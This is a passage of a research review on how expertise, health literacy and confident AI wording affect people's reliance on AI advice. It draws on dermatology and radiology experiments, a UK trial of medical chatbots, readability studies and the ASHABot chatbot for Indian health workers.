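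Comparing physicians with medical students is fairer because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues labelled participants "deferential" if they were correct only on photographs where the AI was also correct. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 13 points. It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. People who did better on a short reasoning test were less deferential too, so part of the difference may come from a habit of reconsidering first answers.

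However, a physician could be labeled deferential without deferring to the AI. Each person saw only two or three photographs on which the AI was wrong, and a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of these wrong about three-quarters of the time. The difference between students and physicians may therefore partly reflect diagnostic skill.

The same problem affects a finding about lay people, though less severely. Lay people who deferred to the AI had been right 65.8% of the time without it, compared with 72.5% for the others. Zewe presents this as a sign that the people who most need help are the most likely to defer. That may be true, but people who are worse at the task are also more likely to miss both of the AI's errors unaided. Deference was more common among lay people aged 55 to 64 and among those with experience of skin disease, so having had a skin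 condition evidently did not protect people the way studying skin disease did.

An experiment with radiologists provides a cleaner comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
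|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well with good suggestions. With bad ones, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but even they were wrong more than half the time. Every participant was a specialist, so a patient reading the same suggestion would presumably be more easily misled.

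Knowing about AI does not seem to substitute for knowing the subject. Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy. The review warns, however, that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs.

### The same pattern outside medicine

Studies of other tasks have found a similar difference between experts and novices. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how experienced tutors and online panel members who had never tutored made teaching decisions with advice from an AI. The novices followed the AI more, which made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept more of its mistakes. The tutors sometimes rejected good advice. Written reasoning from the AI made people less likely to reject right suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones, as in the skin-disease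 experiment.

In the quiz contests in *AI, Take the Wheel*, skilled players matched their trust to the AI's performance better than weaker players did, with a mismatch of 8% compared with 22%.

People who think they are experts can respond to advice much as real experts do. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount good recommendations and novices tended to follow poor ones. Its own study grouped people by self-rated expertise, which may not match what they knew. A man who has read a lot of bad investment advice may reject an assistant's sound answer as firmly as a financial adviser would reject an unsound one. Some people who know little about a subject will therefore rely too little on AI, and a study that uses self-ratings won't identify them as novices.

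Richer advice can lead people to follow an AI more often without helping them judge when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), it raised the share of right answers that participants followed from 68% to 77%, and the share of wrong answers they followed from 56% to 65%. Participants still made more correct decisions overall because the AI was right 75% of the time.

### Why reasons help experts and mislead beginners

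Experts can check an explanation against what they already know, says Orson Xu in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. For a less experienced person, he says, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence", so it can give them another reason to believe the answer.

One photograph in the experiment showed an unusual but harmless mole that the AI called melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. The lay participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, and some asymmetry was visible in the photograph, so the explanation seemed to check out. But to judge the diagnosis, they also needed to know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical, which they could not learn from the photograph or the explanation. A dermatologist has a good idea of how often this happens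 from seeing thousands of harmless moles.

This was typical of the errors. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely invented signs and mostly pointed to features that were ambiguous or only partly present. A lay person looking for false statements would have found few.

A convincing explanation should count for little with a beginner, because it is good evidence only if right answers come with one much more often than wrong answers do. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is right five times out of six and explains every answer fluently. An expert sees through most explanations of wrong answers and a beginner sees through few, so an explanation that seems convincing is stronger evidence for the expert.

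| Reader | Finds the explanation convincing when the AI is right | Finds it convincing when the AI is wrong | Chance the AI is right, given a convincing explanation | Chance the AI is right, given an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 30% | 94% | 42% |
| Beginner | 90% | 85% | 84% | 77% |

Before reading the AI's explanation, an expert and a beginner should both put the chance that its answer is right at 83%. The expert learns a lot from the explanation and should reject the answer if the explanation is unconvincing. Nearly every explanation looks good to the beginner, so reading one should barely change their confidence. But the lay people in the experiment followed the AI more when it gave written reasons.

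Jones and colleagues found something similar in conversation. Their language model was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, but only with participants who were very confident in their first answers. With the others, true and false arguments worked about equally well. The confident participants' scores show that confidence is not the same as knowledge, but people with firm views may have had their own reasons to weigh against the model's.

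Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that the problem goes beyond individual explanations. Many assistants now display "reasoning" steps before an answer, and these steps don't always reflect how the model reached it. Lack and colleagues think such displays make a model look like a mind at work, but that people defer to it only if they also believe it knows better. After all, people see plenty of others as minds without trusting their advice. If this is right, beginners should be more susceptible, because almost any competent-sounding adviser seems to know more than they do.

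The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment of its own. It concludes that developers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. That seems too broad, because hiding the reasons from everyone would take away something experts can use. In the skin-disease experiment, the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI.

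### Seeing the AI's answer first

People may also defer more when they see the AI's advice before making their own decision. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first, although this could be chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, when the advice included written reasons. A likely explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. A physician who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, but one who sees the AI's answer first may look at the photograph for signs that fit it.

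Columbia DBMI's article presents this as a firm finding, saying that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer", but the data are less decisive. After both rounds, people were about equally accurate in either order, and the deferential label has the same flaw here as before.

Even so, the result matters because most reliance experiments have people answer before they see the AI's answer. If order has the effect Xu and colleagues suspect, those experiments understate how much people defer in ordinary use. The difference could be small for complete beginners. Ines could only write down a guess about her aunt's estate, and she might give it up as soon as the assistant disagreed.

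### Confident wording

An answer can also persuade through its tone, without giving reasons. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how often models sound certain when they are wrong and how often people rely on answers that sound certain.

In the first part, three models answered about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and added a phrase saying how sure they were. Crowdworkers rated the strength of the phrases, and classifiers trained on their ratings then rated phrases from two of the models. "I am 100% sure it is" counted as strong and "I think" as weak. When the models used strong wording, OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time on average, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was wrong 49% of the time.

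For the second part, the researchers recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. On average, they relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time.

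Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate the chance that someone relies on a wrong answer when a model sounds certain:

Overreliance risk = chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong × chance that a person relies on strong wording

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o is wrong when it uses strong wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
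| Overreliance risk with GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk with Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

These risks are per strongly worded answer, and models use strong wording more often in some languages than in others. GPT-4o used it in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. Out of 100 answers, however worded, a person would therefore rely on about three strongly worded wrong answers in English and about five in German.

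GPT-4o hedged most of its Japanese answers, but counting hedges is not enough to judge the risk of overreliance. The same bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, probably because phrases like "I think" are more routine in Japanese and carry less doubt. This could matter for people who use an assistant in their second language, although the participants all reported advanced skills in both languages.

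The models date from 2024, and current ones make fewer mistakes, so the error rates are probably out of date. People's responses to wording may have changed less. The product also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which was unavoidable in this experiment because nobody saw the actual answer. Participants were in effect all beginners, since they could judge only by the tone.

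Relying on 65% of confident answers isn't necessarily too much, either. In English, GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right 89% of the time, so a person with no other source would do best to accept them all. Reliance is excessive here because people can look up the answer instead, but someone who can't easily search for a better source, or can't read it, doesn't really have that option.

### The model's confidence and the user's

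Models don't always sound more certain when they are more likely to be right, and users don't always end up more confident in those cases. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording than when it hedged, and the two Llama models showed no clear difference. Users could therefore have learned very little from the tone about which answers to trust.

Training may contribute to models sounding more confident than they should. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and earlier research that Rathi and colleagues cite suggests that people prefer answers that sound certain.

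Leaving out expressions of confidence does not solve the problem, because people relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", even more than on strongly worded ones. Models' answers rarely include a confidence level unless someone asks for it, so most users see plain statements. An assistant that states a wrong answer as plainly as a right one is overconfident, even if it uses no strong wording.

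In the skin-disease experiment, written reasons weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. For physicians, written reasons strengthened that link, even when the AI was wrong. The tasks were different, but this is some evidence that subject knowledge changes what people take from a confident explanation.

Neither study is direct evidence that tone sways people more when they know less about a subject. Rathi and colleagues varied the tone but did not compare people with more and less knowledge of geography. Xu and colleagues compared people with more and less medical knowledge but did not vary the tone, and the written reasons in their study added content as well as confidence. Researchers have also varied tone and disclaimers in medical vignettes. To answer the question, they would need to give the same wrong answer in confident and hesitant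 versions to people who know the subject and people who don't, and see whether the wording makes a bigger difference to the second group.

There is good reason to expect a confident tone to mislead people more when they know less about the subject. A probate lawyer who reads that an aunt's house passes automatically to her nieces can judge the claim, so the tone hardly matters. Ines has little besides the tone to judge by. But the effect could be small if people like Ines already accept plain statements so readily that a more confident tone adds little.

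## What does health-literacy research show?

People with low health literacy seem to be worse at telling good health information from bad, but little evidence suggests that they trust health information more overall. Most of this evidence is about websites, because few researchers have tested AI advice on people with low health literacy. In a large trial of chatbots as medical helpers for the public, the main problems were that participants often left out symptoms and often failed to use the chatbot's correct suggestions, not that they deferred to it.

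### Tests and self-ratings

Researchers measure health literacy by testing people's skills or by asking people to rate their own. In one common test, the Newest Vital Sign, people look at the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream and answer six questions that require reading and simple arithmetic. According to *Validation of the PAM-13 instrument in the Hungarian general population*, 0 or 1 correct answers indicate limited health literacy, 2 or 3 probably limited, and 4 to 6 adequate. Other tests check whether people know medical terms or can fill in words missing from a passage.

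In the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS), a widely used self-rating, people rate how far they agree with eight statements about themselves. One is that they can tell good online health resources from poor ones.

Schulz, Pessina and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Objective and Subjective Health Literacy on Patients' Accurate Judgment*, tested the health literacy of 362 adults in Italy and asked them to rate their own. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Participants also judged screenshots of two mock websites about depression, one covering antidepressants and psychotherapy and the other exaggerating what natural remedies can do. People with high test scores were better at recognising the poor website and had about twice the odds of choosing an effective treatment, but people who rated themselves highly showed no such advantage.

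The two measures differ in subject as well as method, since one covers reading a food label and the other covers searching the internet. *Health literacy, exercise self-efficacy, and physical activity in university students* (2026) warns against attributing differences between such measures to self-rating alone. Still, eHEALS looks like a weak measure. *Does the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS) Measure What it Intends to Measure?* (2011) found no clear link between people's scores and their age or education in two Dutch samples, and concluded that the scale is not a valid measure of eHealth literacy. One likely reason is that people who judge information badly don't notice their mistakes, so they have no reason to rate themselves low.

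The tests can also miss people who struggle with health information, such as Deepak, the accountant. He would probably get all six ice cream questions right and count as having adequate health literacy.

### Judging health websites

*Low Health Literacy and Evaluation of Online Health Information* (Diviani, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 38 studies from 2001 to 2013, before people could ask chatbots for medical advice. Only four measured health literacy itself. Most used education as a stand-in, and none was an experiment.

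Ten of the studies examined how well people judge health information, and most found that people with less education or lower literacy did worse. But five of the ten used some or all of eHEALS, a questionnaire in which people rate their own skills, so those five mainly show who felt less able. In a study of eight adults who read at the level of schoolchildren, seven said it was very easy to find trustworthy health information online.

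In a 2004 study, Benotsch and colleagues asked 324 people with HIV in Atlanta to rate two web pages. One was from a leading medical journal, and the other made unfounded claims about a cure for AIDS. People with lower scores on a health-literacy test rated the page with unfounded claims higher, and the journal's page lower, than others did.

Less educated people trusted online health information less in ten of the 17 studies that compared trust with education, contrary to the usual worry. They trusted it more in two, and the other five found no link or a mixed one. But people who distrust the internet in general can still believe a wrong page. In a German study, both skilled and less skilled searchers doubted online health information, but their doubts disappeared once they had opened a particular website.

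People with low health literacy also used some poor signs of quality. In focus groups, they mentioned a site's position in the search results, the quality of its pictures and celebrity endorsements, as well as who had written it. A chatbot's answer offers few of these signs and has no author whose qualifications readers could check. That could make chatbots harder for everyone to judge, and might even narrow the gap between strong and weak readers, because strong readers would lose signs they used to rely on.

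### A trial of chatbots for medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used an online panel to recruit 1,298 UK adults who roughly matched the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden severe headache at the cinema, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

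The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which means that if about a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the controls did.

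The models were less accurate at choosing the right level of care. On their own, they were right 56.3% of the time, so even people who always followed their advice would often have chosen the wrong level. People using the models were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as controls, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

The controls had good alternatives, so the trial doesn't show that chatbots are worse than no help at all. It also doesn't show that people who read with difficulty should prefer a search engine. Searching requires choosing between pages and reading them, and the controls' advantage might be smaller among people who find that hard.

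### Where the right answers went

The conversations show that right answers disappeared at two points.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

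On average, the models were about 26 percentage points less likely to mention a relevant condition when they relied on a participant's account. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one. More correct answers were therefore lost after the models had given them than before.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to the model's questions, but the other nine did not. In a scenario about gallstones, one participant left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

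Patients can easily omit these details because it takes medical knowledge to know that they matter. Two participants described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as inconsistency in the model, and the second answer was dangerous. But it also shows how much can depend on a detail that a doctor would ask about and a patient has no reason to think important.

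Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be causing the symptoms. The models also made mistakes. One gave a participant in Britain part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

In the second loss, participants dropped correct suggestions, which looks like underreliance, but they rarely had a single right answer to accept or reject. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices from the models' suggestions were little better than random selection.

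A participant who copied every condition the model mentioned would have named a relevant one about 69% of the time, at least twice as often as participants did. That figure overstates the strategy's value, because the scoring required only one relevant condition and didn't penalize wrong ones. A patient with a list of four diseases would still have to decide what to do. Still, participants' lower rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that people believe whatever a chatbot tells them.

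Some participants also showed signs of deference. Two of the 30 seemed to treat the model like a person when they explained their choices, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But another withheld a symptom to test the model's suggestions. People who used GPT-4o were more willing than controls to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they were worse at naming relevant conditions.

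On their own, the 2024 models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Newer models know more medicine, but more knowledge of the conditions in these scenarios could have raised that score by only about five points. Models that ask better questions and make the most important possibility hard to miss could help far more. Bean and colleagues also found that benchmarks and simulated patients did not predict how real people would do.

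### Did less educated people do worse?

The trial does not settle whether chatbots help some groups less than others. Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English fluency, internet use, medical expertise and experience with language models, and tested whether these could have distorted the results. That test does not show whether the benefit differed between groups, and the main article does not report whether people with less education or experience did worse.

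People with low reading literacy would probably have struggled more both to describe their symptoms in writing and to find the important suggestion in the reply. Someone who finds typing difficult might write only "bad headache what do I do". But the trial made participants pick out symptoms from a written scenario that included irrelevant details. A real patient can feel where the pain is, and could answer a simple question about it without having to read anything else.

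The trial probably included few people with very low reading literacy, because participants had to read the scenarios on a website. A panel matched to the national population on characteristics such as age may still differ from it in reading skills.

### Do people notice poor medical answers?

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Three groups of about 100 people then read a mix of answers from doctors and the AI.

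The first group guessed who had written each answer and was right about half of the time, no better than chance. The second group rated the answers from the patient's point of view without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants called it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
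| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer, from 1 to 5 | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. The small differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, but people clearly found the AI's answers easier to understand. Some of the doctors' replies were hurried, ungrammatical and misspelled. This poor writing may have helped the AI's ratings as much as the AI's own persuasiveness did.

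The "low accuracy" label also included answers that no physician had called wrong, such as those that one physician rated accurate and the other three rated "maybe". These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians judged answers without knowing the source, they found no clear difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. The lay participants' similar ratings are therefore weaker evidence of overtrust than the paper's title suggests.

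More worryingly, people rated the AI's weaker answers almost as highly as its better ones. They called fewer of the weaker answers valid, though, so they may have noticed some difference. The third group saw labels that randomly attributed answers to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI. The labels mostly had little effect, although people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

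Shekar and colleagues analyzed participants as one group in these comparisons, so the results don't show whether health literacy made a difference. Most participants were between 18 and 49, and the researchers suspect that they were more comfortable with technology than the general public.

### Trust, tone and disclaimers

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found no link between health literacy and trust in medical chatbots. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. The answers were accurate or inaccurate, confident or tentative in tone, and some carried a disclaimer.

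The study measured health literacy with a single question about how confident people felt in understanding health information. Nine people said they were extremely confident, 44 very confident and 56 somewhat confident, while only six chose a lower rating. Readers can learn almost nothing about low health literacy from six people, especially when they rated themselves.

The estimate is also imprecise. Each step up the five-step confidence scale went with 0.11 points less trust on a seven-point scale, but the plausible range ran from 0.30 points less to 0.07 points more. If the true drop were 0.30 points per step, someone at the bottom of the confidence scale would trust the advice 1.2 points more than someone at the top, which would be a large difference.

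The analysis had a deeper limitation, because it looked for a link between health literacy and overall trust in the answers. People with low health literacy could trust accurate answers less and inaccurate answers more than others do, yet have average trust overall. Benotsch and colleagues found this pattern in judgements of websites. To detect it here, Denecke and Gabarron would have had to test whether the difference in trust between accurate and inaccurate answers was smaller among people with low health literacy.

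Participants as a whole distinguished accurate answers from inaccurate ones. On average, about 75% agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and about 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. They did worst with an inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision, which 36% accepted. The researchers judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review. They also showed everyone the conversations in the same order, with three answers to each health problem, so participants could compare answers, which someone with one answer from one chatbot cannot do.

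Tone made little difference, and people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. These influences are hard to separate because the study's 15 conversations did not cover every combination of accuracy, tone and health problem, and the wording of the disclaimers varied. Still, the results give little evidence that a standard line about consulting a professional will protect people, and it adds to the reading for those who find reading difficult.

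Other research also suggests that too little trust can be a problem, as well as too much. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 American adults to judge advice that supposedly came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the same advice more credible from the human nurse. They also found accurate advice less credible if it went against common sense, particularly when the stakes were high. One example was advice to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Someone who doubts that advice may only make an unnecessary trip to hospital, which many people would reasonably accept. Doubting surprising advice is more dangerous when the advice is to go to hospital at once.

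People who feel more competent with health information may be keener users of medical AI. Sönmez (2026), in *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI*, surveyed 354 adults in Istanbul and found that those who rated their own health literacy higher viewed medical AI more favourably (correlation 0.51). Both measures were self-ratings, so the result may partly reflect general confidence, and only 7% of participants had no education beyond high school. The result still fits the older finding that less educated people tend to trust online health information less.

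### Responding to signs of quality

Clearer information about quality might help weaker readers if they are worse at telling good advice from bad. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such information on 340 American patients. Participants compared 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch that used AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. For each pair, they chose the device they would trust more and the one they would rather use. The researchers varied the information on the labels, such as accuracy and official approval, to calculate how much each item changed people's choices.

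| Change in the label | Measure | High reading health literacy | Low reading health literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High performance instead of low | Trust | +22 points | +11 points |
| High performance instead of low | Willingness to use | +21 points | +8 points |
| Mention of regulatory approval | Trust | +25 points | +14 points |
| Mention of regulatory approval | Willingness to use | +20 points | +6 points |

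A gain of 22 points roughly means that people trusted the high-performance device about 61% of the time and the low-performance one about 39%. The weaker readers' gain of 11 points means about 55% and 45%, so they still favoured the better device, but by half as much.

This may be because some people understood the figures but cared less about them, while others skipped them or chose almost at random by the tenth pair. Difficulty with numbers may also have contributed, since the performance information involved accuracy rates and people who were worse with numbers gave it less weight when choosing a device. But regulatory approval involves no arithmetic, and the gap for that was just as wide.

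Low familiarity with AI had the opposite effect. Information about performance raised willingness to use the device by 18 points among people less familiar with AI, compared with 11 points among those who knew it well. Mentioning that a healthcare provider would check the results raised it by 25 points in the less familiar group and 10 points in the other. A newcomer to AI who reads well may therefore respond especially strongly to signs of quality, while a poor reader may miss them. A study that grouped both as "low-literacy" could find no effect.

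If weaker readers respond less to signs of quality, they could come to more harm than others even if they don't trust AI any more. Suppose that two people each ask 100 questions of an assistant that is right 90% of the time and 100 of one that is right 60% of the time. Neither can tell which individual answers are wrong, but one of them notices that the first assistant is better.

| | Follows the good assistant | Follows the poor assistant | Answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
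|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices quality | 80% | 40% | 120 | 24 |
| Does not notice quality | 60% | 60% | 120 | 30 |

Both people follow 120 answers, but the first follows 24 wrong ones and the second follows 30, a quarter more. The second also follows fewer right ones, 90 compared with 96.

Labels could also widen the gap between the two groups. If a label steers strong readers away from a poor product more than it steers weak readers, the people left using that product will increasingly be those least able to check it. Both groups in the experiment made better choices with the information, so this risk doesn't justify withholding it, but it is a reason to measure a label's effect on weak readers separately.

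The experiment is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because people judged a device from its label and never saw its advice. "Low" reading health literacy was also relative, since only four participants had no education beyond high school and about 78% of those who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers also compared many subgroups, so some differences are likely due to chance, although the gaps for performance and approval were large. Zhu and colleagues did not report a clear literacy gap for the statement that a healthcare provider checks the results. That statement may be easier to understand than a pair of accuracy rates.

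### How hard are chatbots' health answers to read?

Researchers usually estimate reading difficulty with formulas that count words, sentences and syllables. Kara, Ozduran and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the readability, quality, and reliability of responses*, give the formula for the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached:

Grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

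American health bodies recommend writing patient materials at a grade 6 reading level or below, the level of a child aged about 11 or 12. "Take the pills with food so they do not upset your stomach" scores about grade 3. "Administer the medication with meals to minimise gastrointestinal discomfort" has fewer words but scores about grade 19 because the words are so long.

Current chatbots usually exceed that level, by widely varying amounts. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) tested answers about a wrist injury. The typical answer was at about grade 8 for ChatGPT 5.5, 9 for Perplexity and 11 for Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On recovery from back surgery, *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026) found averages close to grade 7 for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But on depression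 after childbirth, *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots* (2026) found averages from about grade 13 for ChatGPT-5 to 15 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The topic and the question may matter as much as the model. The researchers also chose the questions, and a patient's own wording might lead to a simpler or more confusing answer.

Answers can be easier to read without being less accurate. In the wrist study, 8 of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, though the researchers considered none of it potentially harmful. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose answers were generally harder to read.

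A low grade level does not guarantee that people understand an answer. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found that 31 of 150 answers about mouth ulcers met the grade 6 target, but it warns that readability formulas do not measure comprehension. The formulas also do not account for total length. In the back surgery study, ChatGPT's and Claude's answers had almost the same grade level, although their average lengths differed by nearly 170 words. Tomasz, the plumber who reads slowly, could still miss a warning near the end of a long answer written in simple sentences.

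People's ratings of their own understanding are also unreliable. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, the AI answers were about as hard to read as university-level text by one common formula, yet participants rated their understanding at about 4.5 out of 5. Either the formula overstated the difficulty or participants understood less than they thought. By the same formula, the AI's answers and the doctors' did not clearly differ in difficulty, although participants found the AI's easier.

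Difficult text may make people less likely to check advice. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes a survey of 487 adults who had looked for health information with generative AI. Those who found the task more mentally demanding were less inclined to verify the advice and more inclined to follow it unchecked. The survey measured intentions at one point in time, so it doesn't prove that the effort caused the difference. But it suggests that a hard answer could leave some readers too tired to question it, so that they rely on it too much, while others give up and miss good advice.

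Simpler writing can greatly improve understanding. *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education* (2026) cites a study that rewrote material on diabetic foot care from a grade 11 to a grade 6 reading level. The share of readers who could understand it on their own rose from under 20% to over 60%. Those readers were students, so the benefit for adults who read with difficulty could be larger or smaller. The paper also warns that oversimplifying can remove important details.

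Chatbots can already avoid some of that trade-off. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions* (2026), experts judged leaflets that three chatbots had written about uncommon eye diseases. Asking for a seventh-grade reading level did not clearly reduce accuracy or completeness, and the experts complained much less about jargon. They still noticed omissions, most often about the need for long-term check-ups. But patients have to know they can ask for a simpler version, and first-time users may assume the first answer is the only one available.

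## How do people new to digital tools use AI advice in practice?

People new to AI often come to treat an assistant as an authority, but how readily they follow its mistakes can depend on who seems to be giving the advice. The fullest evidence comes from village health workers in India with little or no experience of chatbots. In one experiment, workers with an average of 15 years in the job said they would follow 60% of an assistant's wrong answers about their work.

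These women were first-time users of AI, but most had finished secondary school and all had some medical training. Studies of people who can barely read are fewer and much smaller.

### How ASHABot worked

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), local women who get three to four weeks of initial training and then help their neighbours with pregnancy, vaccination and contraception. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions in Hindi over WhatsApp. Twenty ASHAs in the state of Rajasthan had access to it for 107 days in 2024.

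An ASHA could type a question, speak it or tap one that ASHABot suggested. ASHABot searched a collection of handbooks and guidelines curated by doctors, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote an answer from the search results. If the collection held no answer, ASHABot replied that it had no answer and sent the question to several of the nurses who supervise ASHAs. Once at least three nurses agreed, ASHABot combined their replies and sent the result to the ASHA. A doctor had to approve the new answer before it was added to the collection.

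When ASHABot could not answer a health question, it asked nurses, but they rarely provided an answer either. ASHABot could not answer 264 of the 1,612 questions it received. It prompted the nurses 6,915 times and got 788 replies, which produced an agreed answer to only 19 of the 264 questions (7%). Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHA had usually found out some other way. The nurses got nothing for the extra work, and some did not want a record of what they didn't know.

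The ASHAs tapped a suggested question for 1,040 of their 1,761 messages, spoke 470 and typed 251. Suggestions help people who find it hard to type or phrase a question, but the suggested question may not be the one that matters most for the patient.

### From checking to trusting

At first, ASHAs tested ASHABot with questions they could already answer, and sometimes checked its other answers with a nurse, a doctor or a handbook. The answers passed these checks, so they checked less and less. They also said they would be more inclined to believe ASHABot than their nurse if the two disagreed. Its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry, and one woman reasoned that "whatever the government says is correct". They also had grounds to doubt the nurses. One ASHA had reported a nurse to a doctor for giving a pregnant woman a deworming drug three months too early.

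The chatbot's answers reached many people who never used it. One ASHA played an answer about protecting newborns from heat to 16 or 17 colleagues. She also showed two village women an answer that correctly explained that a contraceptive injection does not cause infertility, and both came for the injection the next morning. A wrong answer could have spread just as easily.

Ramjee and colleagues conclude that some ASHAs relied too much on the chatbot, ASHABot, although their training had included a warning about errors. The evidence is indirect, because overreliance has to be inferred from the lack of reported mistakes. In a pilot, field staff marked 9 of ASHABot's 299 substantive answers (3%) as inaccurate. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,348 answers that ASHAs later received to health questions would have been wrong, yet none of the women reported catching a mistake. The interviews turned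 up only two disagreements with ASHABot, both from its heaviest user. ASHABot was right both times, but she kept her mistaken belief. In one case, about whether to take iron tablets on an empty stomach, her nurse had agreed with her. These were the only documented errors of judgement, and both were cases of underreliance.

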